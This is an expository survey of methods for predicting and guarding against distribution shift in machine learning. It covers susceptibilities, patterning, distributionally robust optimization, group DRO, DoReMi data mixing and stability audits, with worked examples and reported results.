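In the line-fitting example from the previous section, the covariance formula gives the same answer as the influence function. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution around $\theta = 0.692$ with variance $1/(2.6\,n\beta)$. The formula then gives a slope of −2.13 per unit of $h$. Mixing in group B raises its share of the data by $0.9h$, so this is −2.37 per unit of B's share.

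If we replace $\theta$ with a sum of two parameters, $a + b$, infinitely many pairs fit the data equally well, so the Hessian has no inverse and the influence function is undefined. The average of $a + b$ over the distribution still responds to the data as before, provided that a weak prior keeps the distribution from spreading without limit along the flat direction.

Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that if the minimum is unique and the Hessian is invertible, the susceptibility equals the influence function divided by $n\beta$, plus corrections that shrink as $1/(n\beta)^2$.

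The local posterior damps this result, because pulling the cloud toward $\theta^*$ has the same effect as adding $\gamma/(n\beta)$ to the curvature in every direction. Baker and colleagues used $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 30$, which adds 10. In the one-parameter example, where the curvature is 2.6, those settings would shrink the slope from −2.13 to −0.44. Like a damped influence function, a local susceptibility can therefore greatly understate how much retraining would change the model.

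### From single examples to any shift

The susceptibility to a single example $z$ is

$$\chi_z = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_z - L],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that example. Like influences, these values average to zero over the training distribution. They also add up in the same way, because covariance is linear, so the response to any probe distribution is an average over its examples:

$$\chi(\phi; p') = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p'}[\chi_z].$$

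A similar formula applies to the weights of a fixed training set. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the posterior, then at equal weights

$$\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle}{\partial w_i} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \ell_i].$$

Elliott and Murfet point out that this is exact for any such posterior, with or without flat directions, and at any dataset size. The statistician Paul Gustafson studied the same derivative in 1996 and called it local case sensitivity.

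When the observable is the loss on a second example, the derivative is the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues introduced in 2025 to trace a network's predictions back to its training data without computing a Hessian. It is large when the losses on the two examples tend to rise and fall together across the distribution of models. In that case, giving one example more weight lowers the expected loss on the other.

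### Estimating the covariance

To sample the cloud, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained parameters, it repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\Big] + \eta_t.$$

The first term in the brackets is the loss gradient on a small batch of $m$ examples, and the second pulls the parameters back toward $\theta^*$. The random noise $\eta_t$, with variance $\varepsilon$, keeps the parameters moving. If the step size $\varepsilon$ is small and the process runs long enough, it visits parameter settings roughly in proportion to their posterior density. The researchers evaluate the observable and the losses of interest at each recorded draw, then calculate covariances across the draws.

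To estimate susceptibilities to single tokens (words or pieces of words), Baker and colleagues ran four SGLD chains of 100 draws each. A correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.05 even if all 400 draws were independent, and successive SGLD draws are not. Weak effects of single examples are therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

The mathematical theory assumes an ideal sampler. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) compares the covariance under a posterior built from $n$ examples with that under a posterior built from the true data distribution. It proves that the difference tends to zero as $n\beta \to \infty$ and $\beta \to 0$. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the average error also tends to zero. The proof covers models with flat directions, which is the main advance over theory based on the Hessian.

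The theorem also requires the density ratio to exist and have a finite fourth moment, which excludes shifts outside the support and those with very extreme weights.

The theorem does not establish how many examples are enough or guarantee a small relative error. When the Hessian is invertible, both covariances shrink toward zero as $n\beta$ grows, so their difference would vanish even if the relative error stayed large, but a forecast depends on the covariance multiplied by $n\beta$.

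Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave aside the error from SGLD. They cite earlier work showing that with a constant step size this error persists however long the sampler runs, and note that the standard convergence guarantees rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method and say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

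A local sampler can also miss whole regions of the posterior. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet simulate a magnet made of 400 spins. At low temperature, nearly all the spins point the same way, either up or down. The simulation became stuck in one of these two states and measured covariances near zero, although the true covariances, taken over both states, are large. They compare this to neural networks, where a local posterior also stays in one basin of the loss. If a shift in the data would lead training to a different solution, the local susceptibility may not reveal it.

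### The response matrix of a small transformer

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to study the attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and this model has two layers of eight. For each head, they defined an observable that measures how far the overall loss rises above its trained value when only that head's parameters vary. Up to scale, the observable's average is a local learning coefficient, which measures how complex the head's solution is. A head has a negative susceptibility for a token when changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. They interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive value as the head suppressing it.

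They drew 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents and legal opinions, and arranged the susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads whose susceptibilities vary most across tokens.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Interpretation |
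|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets |

The second component is the most informative about structure. Earlier research had identified five heads in this model as its induction circuit, which predicts that a repeated sequence in a text will continue as it did before. All five had positive loadings on the second component, and the other eleven heads had negative ones. The circuit's heads also had positive loadings in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points. The match was looser for brackets.

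They also checked that single-token susceptibilities add up to the response to a whole dataset. One first-layer head had an unusually negative response to code. Adding up its responses to 163,000 tokens of code gave a predicted susceptibility of −0.040, while the direct estimate was between −0.05 and −0.06. This head was especially sensitive to the space character, which is common in code and accounted for much of the effect. Across all heads and datasets, the correlation between the two calculations was 0.958, and the slope was 9.79, compared with a theoretical value of 10.

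This is good evidence that the responses are additive. But both numbers in each comparison are covariances from SGLD, so the check cannot show whether a model retrained on more code would change as predicted. The observables also measure the complexity of individual heads, not the model's answers.

The method extends to larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using a 14-million-parameter language model. They found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model responds similarly, such as the left brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, another interpretability method, had found in a related 70-million-parameter model. Baker and colleagues report that analyzing every attention head in one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model cost around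 $5,000. Most of the computation comes from sampling separately for each head. An observable that depends on the whole model, such as the probability of a reply, requires only one set of samples.

### Patterning: choosing the data to get a desired change

The matrix predicts how a given reweighting will change the observables. Patterning, which Wang and Murfet introduced in 2026, runs the calculation in reverse to find a reweighting that should produce a desired change.

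Let $X_{ji}$ be the susceptibility of observable $j$ to training example $i$, and let $s_i = w_i - 1$ be the change in that example's weight. The changes in weight sum to zero, so the total weight stays the same. To first order, the averages of the observables change by

$$\Delta\mu = \beta X s.$$

There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings produce the same change. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $X^+$ selects the smallest one, measured by the sum of squared weight changes:

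$$s = \frac{1}{\beta}\,X^+\Delta\mu.$$

If no reweighting achieves the target exactly, the formula gives the one that comes closest.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there is one observable, for which three training examples have susceptibilities 3, −1 and −2. To raise the observable by 1.4, the formula changes the weights in proportion to the susceptibilities, giving 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The predicted change is $0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.4$. For a change of 14, the formula gives weights of 4, 0 and −1. The negative weight would reward the model for getting the third example wrong, and no data distribution can have negative weights. Elliott and Murfet warn that for large changes the weights can become negative or the linear approximation can fail.

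With several observables, the size of the reweighting needed for a given change depends on the singular values of $X$, which measure how strongly the model responds to different patterns of reweighting. The pseudo-inverse divides by these values, so changes along directions with small singular values require large reweightings. In the second layer of Baker and colleagues' transformer, the second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads, but the first component has about 254 times its variance. On their standardized scale, moving the heads along the second component would therefore take a reweighting about 16 times as large as moving them equally far along the first.

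Small singular values also magnify sampling error. If the estimate of a singular value $\sigma$ is off by a small amount $\delta$, its reciprocal is off by about $\delta/\sigma^2$. Noise can also create small singular values where the true matrix has none, and the pseudo-inverse then produces large, meaningless changes in the weights. Elliott and Murfet show that replacing $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, for a fixed positive $\lambda$, solves this problem. With an ideal sampler, the estimate then converges to the correct value of the modified formula, which by design falls short of the full target.

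In experiments on the induction circuit and parenthesis balancing, Wang and Murfet used the calculation to choose which examples to emphasize, but they set the strength of the change separately.

### The proposed link to generalization

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues for connecting this research to distribution shift. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data and still compute their answers differently. Tests on similar data cannot distinguish them, but they may behave very differently in a new environment. The paper attributes this difference in behavior to the networks' internal algorithms and representations, which are shaped by patterns in the training data. If so, a tool that connects data to internal structure could help developers anticipate behavior under a shift, and patterning could help them change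 it.

The covariance identity is a theorem, but much of this argument is hypothesis. Gordon and colleagues call it a "natural hypothesis" that internal structure forms in response to patterns in the data, and their clusters and the induction result support it in small models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for the further step from structure to behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but work on susceptibilities has not established it. The theory also describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favors.

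Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that developers may not need such a theory, since machine learning has come this far by trial and error. They reply that engineers could build early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to run engines safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. The analogy supports developing a theory of generalization, but gives little reason to expect this one to work.

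In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) poses an open question: whether susceptibilities could help identify the change in training data needed "to elicit a target change in behaviour". This is part of a larger problem that the agenda calls eliciting bad contexts, which means using information inside an AI system to construct situations in which it might behave maliciously. Developers could then train on data that better resemble deployment. Patterning offers a first-order answer when the target is a small change in an average over nearby models. But it produces weights for the training data, and finding an input that makes an already trained model misbehave is a different task.

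## Distributionally robust optimization: training against the worst reweighting

Influence functions and susceptibilities can predict the effect of a shift only after someone has specified it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is for developers who can't specify the shift in advance. They choose how large a reweighting to guard against, then train the model to minimize its loss under the worst reweighting within that limit. If the deployment data match a different reweighting within the limit, the average loss can be no higher. DRO therefore aims to bound the loss rather than predict it.

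### The worst case over a ball of distributions

In terms of the density ratio $r$, the average loss in deployment is $\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r\,\ell]$. DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{r:\,D(r)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[r(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $D$ is a divergence such as KL or chi-squared, and the weights $r$ must be nonnegative and average 1. The permitted distributions form a ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the problem as a game between a learner, who picks the model, and an adversary, who picks the weights.

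Every distribution in such a ball is a reweighting, so the ceiling does not cover inputs outside the support. Some researchers instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Distributions in a Wasserstein ball can include new inputs, and Hu and colleagues note that using such a ball can protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

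The inner maximum has one unknown weight for every example, but it reduces to a search over a single number. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, sets a price $\tau$ on each unit of KL divergence and maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r\ell] - \tau(\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r\log r] - \rho)$. At a given price, the best weights for the adversary are

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{tr}[e^{\ell/\tau}]},$$

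which grow exponentially with the loss. Substituting them back gives the dual problem:

$$\max_{D_{KL}\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r\,\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

A large radius corresponds to a small penalty coefficient on the divergence, which lets the adversary concentrate the weight on the examples with the highest losses. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the duals for the family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

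One member of this family puts no price on divergence at all and simply caps the weights at $1/a$, for some fraction $a$. The adversary then gives the full weight of $1/a$ to the fraction $a$ of the data with the highest losses and zero to everything else. The resulting worst case is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $a$. Its dual is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min_{c}\Big\{c + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[\max(0,\ \ell - c)\big]\Big\},$$

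and the best $c$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of the data and 1.1 on the other 10%. Its CVaR is 1.1 for the worst tenth and 0.6 for the worst fifth, half of which has the lower loss.

These problems are practical to solve on large datasets. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms for CVaR and chi-squared balls. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations they need does not depend on the size of the training set. On the image datasets MNIST and ImageNet, they were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use the full dataset at each step.

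### Small balls and the variance of the loss

When the ball is small, the worst case has a simple form. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the loss over the training data, and let $s = 1/\tau$. Raising $s$ slightly above zero moves the reweighted average loss from $\mu$ to about $\mu + s\sigma^2$ and uses about $s^2\sigma^2/2$ of KL divergence. Setting the divergence equal to $\rho$ gives $s = \sqrt{2\rho}/\sigma$, and therefore

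$$\max_{D_{KL}\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{tr}[r\,\ell] \approx \mu + \sqrt{2\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

Lam proves this for losses that vary and do not have very heavy tails. He also derives the next term, $\kappa_3\rho/(3\sigma^2)$, where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. This term is positive when a few examples have much higher losses than the rest.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, obtain the same formula for the chi-squared divergence, where $\rho$ is half the divergence. In their argument, a reweighting raises the average loss by $\mathbb{E}_{tr}[(r-1)(\ell-\mu)]$, which is at most $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}}\,\sigma$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches that limit by making $r-1$ proportional to $\ell-\mu$, so the formula is exact for chi-squared as long as this doesn't require a negative weight.

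In the two-loss example, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09. The worst reweighting always raises the share of the high-loss group, which starts at 10%.

| KL radius $\rho$ | High-loss share in the worst case | Exact worst-case loss | $\mu+\sqrt{2\rho\sigma^2}$ | With the next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13.1% | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.231 |
| 0.044 | 20% | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.301 |
| 0.511 | 50% | 0.600 | 0.503 | 0.639 |
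| 2.303 | 100% | 1.100 | 0.844 | 1.458 |

The variance formula is accurate to within 0.002 at the smallest radius, but at the largest it falls 0.26 short of the true worst case. Adding the next term there gives a value above any loss in the data. Measuring the size of the reweighting by chi-squared divergence removes the error in this example. Moving the group from 10% to 100% is a chi-squared divergence of 9, and $0.2 + \sqrt{9\times0.09}$ is exactly 1.1, the true worst case. With more varied losses, the easiest examples reach a weight of zero sooner, and beyond that point the chi-squared formula overstates the worst case.

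The variance formula also connects DRO to the derivatives in the previous sections. For a fixed model, an example's influence on the average loss is its own loss minus the mean, so $\sigma$ is the root mean square influence. Lam points out that the same holds for more complicated quantities, with the influence function in place of the loss. To first order, a reweighting of KL size $\rho$ can therefore move any smooth quantity, including the parameters of a retrained model, by at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the root mean square of its influences. In the earlier line-fitting example, the influences on $\theta$ have a root mean square of 0.71, so a reweighting of size 0.005 should lower $\theta$ by at most 0.071, compared with a true maximum of 0.069.

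Training against a small ball amounts to adding a penalty for uneven losses. For example, ordinary training selects the two-loss model, whose average loss is 0.20, over a model with a loss of 0.21 on every example. DRO selects the second model at any KL radius above about 0.0006, because no reweighting can raise its loss. Penalizing the variance directly is hard to optimize, since the variance may not be convex in the parameters even when the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case loss stays convex, so it is a convenient substitute. In their classification experiments, minimizing it improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

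Their theory, however, addresses sampling error rather than distribution shift. They shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$, so the penalty shrinks like a margin of error. The theory guarantees that the loss on fresh data from the same source will probably not exceed the worst-case value by much. Guarding against distribution shift requires a fixed radius, because more training data do not make the shift smaller.

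### Pessimism, outliers and classification error

The main objection to DRO with a fixed radius is that the ball contains too many implausible shifts. A KL ball of radius $\rho$ includes every distribution that spreads its weight evenly over a fraction $e^{-\rho}$ of the data. At a radius of 2.303, that fraction can be any tenth of the data, even if the examples have nothing in common. A real shift might make patients over 70 more common, but it is unlikely to select exactly the patients whom the model misdiagnoses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that training against a large ball can produce models that "optimize for implausible worst-case distributions".

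Mislabeled examples make this worse, because they tend to have high losses however good the model is. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and cites DORO, a 2021 method that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. This helps with bad labels, but the loss alone does not distinguish a mislabeled example from one in a rare group that the model has not learned, because both have high losses.

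Hu and colleagues proved that when classifiers are judged by their error rate, as they usually are, minimizing the worst-case error over the whole ball gives the same answer as ordinary training. The error rate counts a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The adversary therefore gains equally from adding weight to any wrong answer, and the worst-case error depends only on how many there are. At a KL radius of 0.5, a classifier with 5% errors has a worst-case error of about 38%, and one with 10% errors has nearly 50%. The classifier with the lower error on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error, up to the point where the worst case reaches 100%.

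In practice, developers train classifiers on smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, because the error rate is hard to optimize. Hu and colleagues show that with standard losses of this kind, DRO still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, provided the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. For limited models with a single output, such as binary classifiers, any solution DRO converges to is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. DRO may still be useful for regression, where models are usually trained and evaluated with the same loss and a steeper loss may make them more robust.

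Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. Users sort the training data into groups, for instance by class or by the place where someone collected them, and the adversary may change only the proportions of the groups. For a modest chi-squared radius $\delta$, the worst-case error is then

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g (R_g - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall error rate, $R_g$ is the error rate in group $g$, and $p_g$ is the group's share. This is the variance formula again, applied to groups. Two classifiers with the same overall error can now have very different worst cases, depending on how evenly they spread their mistakes.

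Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers in 12 settings with a KL radius of 0.5. On the Adult dataset, with the two classes as groups, ordinary training had an average error of 15.3% and an error of 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions. Unrestricted DRO gave nearly the same errors (15.4% and 30.4%). DRO over groups raised the average error to 18.7% but cut the worst-case error to 19.1%. DRO over groups lowered the worst-case error in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was a set of satellite images, where the average error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case error did not improve.

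### Group DRO

If the adversary may choose any mix of groups, the worst mix puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. There is no radius to choose. The set of shifts is wide, since a group can grow from 1% of the data to all of it, but it has only as many dimensions as there are groups.

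Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm that solves this problem during ordinary gradient training. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups, and the weights sum to 1.

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with probability $1/m$, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
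4. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell$, with a second step size $\eta_\theta$.
5. Return to the first step.

Suppose there are four groups with weights of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. An example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to 0.289 and lowers each of the others to 0.237. Groups that keep producing high losses gradually gain weight and have more influence on the parameter updates. An earlier method picked the single worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. The gradual method's training time is within 5% of ordinary training's, and for convex losses its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

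They tested it in 2019 on datasets with a misleading pattern. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. The groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether their hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, so a model can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on both datasets.

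With standard settings, the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so almost no loss remained in any group for reweighting to act on. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on test images was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%. Group DRO helped more when the researchers greatly increased the penalty on large parameters, which prevented the networks from fitting every image. Its worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while that of ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because ordinary training favored average accuracy over accuracy on the rare groups. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5% and 87.8%. The term compensates for the tendency of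 small groups to do worse on test data than on training data.

A final comparison, with each method tuned separately, included simple upweighting, which samples every group equally often. It also covered MultiNLI, where a language model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading cue.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training and group DRO |
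|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0%, 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9%, 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8%, 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, upweighting provides most of the benefit, and group DRO adds a further gain of only about one and a half to two standard errors. On MultiNLI, upweighting does slightly worse than ordinary training, and group DRO is clearly better. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized one rare group at the expense of the others.

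They also proved that if the loss is convex in the parameters, the DRO solution minimizes the loss under some fixed reweighting of the training data. DRO for a convex model therefore amounts to finding the right weights, but such weights may not exist if the model is nonconvex. In their counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst case of 1.0. Neural networks are nonconvex, so even a forecast of how a network responds to every possible reweighting could miss the most robust solution.

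More recent work applies group DRO to other kinds of uncertainty about the future mix. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats patients with different combinations of medical tests as groups, since doctors may change which tests they order. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty and trains language models against the worst bin, so that easy prompts do not dominate training. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* uses DRO to set the mix of subjects when one language model learns from several others. It identifies three instabilities that arise when the loss signals are noisy and corrects them using statistical methods for heavy-tailed noise.

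### Choosing the training data of language models

Developers train language models on text from many sources, or domains, and must decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose these proportions, with the domains as groups. They first trained a small reference model on a default mix. They then trained a proxy model of the same size with group DRO and averaged the domain weights over the whole run. Finally, they discarded the proxy and trained a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn according to the averaged weights.

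The second step does not use the raw loss, since some text is unpredictable for any model and group DRO would pour weight into it. It uses the excess loss instead, which is how much worse the proxy does than the reference model:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i} \alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and $L_i$ is the average loss per token in that domain. A high excess loss indicates that the text is learnable but the proxy has not learned it yet. (In the algorithm, negative differences for single tokens count as zero.)

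Xie and colleagues applied this to the Pile, a public text collection with 22 domains. They used models with 280 million parameters to set the domain weights for a model with 8 billion, which took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. The weight of general web pages (Pile-CC) rose from 11% to 61%, and the weight of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the baseline after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those with reduced weights. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very random text need few examples, and that training on the remaining domains also improves predictions on such text.

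This result shows that predicting the effect of a reweighting one group at a time can go wrong. Predictions of arXiv papers can improve even when arXiv papers get less weight, so the effects of one domain on another can outweigh the direct effect. The weights also depend on the proxy. A 1-billion-parameter proxy gave the largest increase to a different collection of web pages than the 280-million-parameter proxy did. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the larger proxy's weights was worse than the one trained with the smaller proxy's weights, but still better than the baseline.

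Later comparisons are less favorable to DoReMi. The 2025 version of *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with equal proportions, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of domains. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. DoReMi's perplexity was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on three combinations and up to 6.9 points higher on the other three, from a baseline of 41.6. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DoReMi's update rule, which implicitly assumes that training on a domain lowers the loss only in that domain. They found that, over a short stretch of training, each domain's loss depended almost linearly on the proportions, but with substantial coefficients on the proportions of other domains. Their method, which estimates all the coefficients during training, beat equal proportions on all six combinations.

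Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. They trained billion-parameter models with each method's domain weights and measured average accuracy on 13 benchmarks. RegMix fits a regression to the results of many small training runs, while ByDoRe, the method they propose, learns a probability distribution over domain weights.

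| Method | 17 domains of the Pile | Only GitHub code and Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by people | 45.75% | 37.72% |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | 38.18% |
| RegMix | 48.22% | 33.15% |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% | 38.35% |

DoReMi beats the human choice in both settings, including the second, where RegMix does badly. But in the first, training on Pile-CC alone scored 47.83%, so the rest of DoReMi's mix added only about 0.1 points. Yuan and colleagues also found that DoReMi's domain weights oscillated throughout training, and that ByDoRe found its weights with less than an eightieth of the computation DoReMi needed.

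DoReMi is still a standard baseline, and *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for choosing training data, includes it. But the Allen Institute for AI took the regression approach for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) explain that developers generally consider regression on many small runs simpler to implement, and they cite the doubts about DoReMi's update rule. All these comparisons measure the mixes' average performance, so they show whether DRO is a good way to choose training data but not whether it protects a model from a bad shift.

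### Which groups to guard against

Group DRO avoids the pessimism of a large ball only if someone can name the groups in advance and label every training example with its group. Its guarantee does not cover a shift within a group, such as a new kind of patient over 70. The experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA do not test this weakness, because the researchers built the misleading pattern or knew of it beforehand, and measured accuracy on the same groups they had trained on.

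Sagawa and colleagues reply that many real shifts do follow groups that people can specify, such as patient demographics or the laboratory batch of a biological sample. They also report that worst-group accuracy stayed high under group DRO when they specified the groups imperfectly. Hu and colleagues recommend grouping examples by the time and place of collection, because examples from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together. Difficulty bins and text sources require even less foresight, since developers can compute the bins and usually have a record of the sources.

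Using more groups covers more shifts but brings back the original problem. Xie and colleagues expect finer domains to improve DoReMi, but warn that if the domains are very fine, DRO may put all the weight on a small set of worst-case examples. If every example is its own group, group DRO minimizes the largest loss in the dataset, which may well belong to a mislabeled example.

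## Stability audits: how much reweighting a fixed model withstands

A stability audit uses the worst reweighting to test an existing model, rather than to train a new one as DRO does. The auditor keeps the model fixed and looks for a reweighting of the test data that makes its average loss unacceptable. Proponents treat the model's sensitivity to reweighting as a diagnostic, which can expose a weakness before anyone knows what the deployment data will be.

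Stability audits measure evaluation sensitivity, so they need no retraining, Hessian or first-order estimate. The auditor needs only the model's loss on each test example, not the model itself.

### The smallest shift that breaks a model

In DRO, someone has to choose the size of the shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, have the user choose the highest tolerable average loss, $y$, and then calculate the smallest shift that reaches it:

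$$I_y = \inf_{r}\big\{D_{KL}(r) : \mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell] \ge y\big\},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the test data. They argue that engineers can judge a tolerable loss from experience but have little feeling for a KL divergence. As in DRO, the worst weights grow exponentially with the loss, and the search reduces to a single number:

$$I_y = \sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda \ell}]\big\}.$$

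Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on three age groups and will accept an average error rate of up to 15%. The model's average error rate on the test data is 8%.

| Age group | Share of test data | Error rate | Share in the smallest breaking shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 2% | 27% |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| Over 70 | 10% | 30% | 36% |

At $\lambda = 6.75$, the factor $e^{\lambda\ell}$ multiplies the three shares by 1.14, 1.96 and 7.58. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the last column, where the average error is 15%. The KL divergence of this mix from the original is 0.263, so any age mix with a smaller divergence keeps the error below 15%. A mix with a larger divergence may still be harmless. For example, a clinic that treats only patients under 40 has a divergence of 0.69, but the model's error there is 2%.

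How much reweighting a model withstands depends heavily on what may shift. If the weights can differ between individual patients, the adversary only has to raise the share of misdiagnosed patients from 8% to 15%, a divergence of 0.027. The result then depends only on the overall error rate, as Hu and colleagues found for distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

Namkoong and colleagues therefore restricted the shift when they audited three models trained on 2015 data from a US health survey. The models predicted whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed only the distribution of ten variables, such as employment and years of education, to change. A second machine-learning model estimated the error rate for each combination of those variables. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the usual rate.

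| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability $I_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

On later surveys, up to 2018, LightGBM's performance fell substantially while the other two models' performance stayed steady. LightGBM relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that variable changed a lot. The audit had identified LightGBM as the weakest model using only 2015 data. But logistic regression also scored well above the random forest in the audit, although the two later performed about equally well. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

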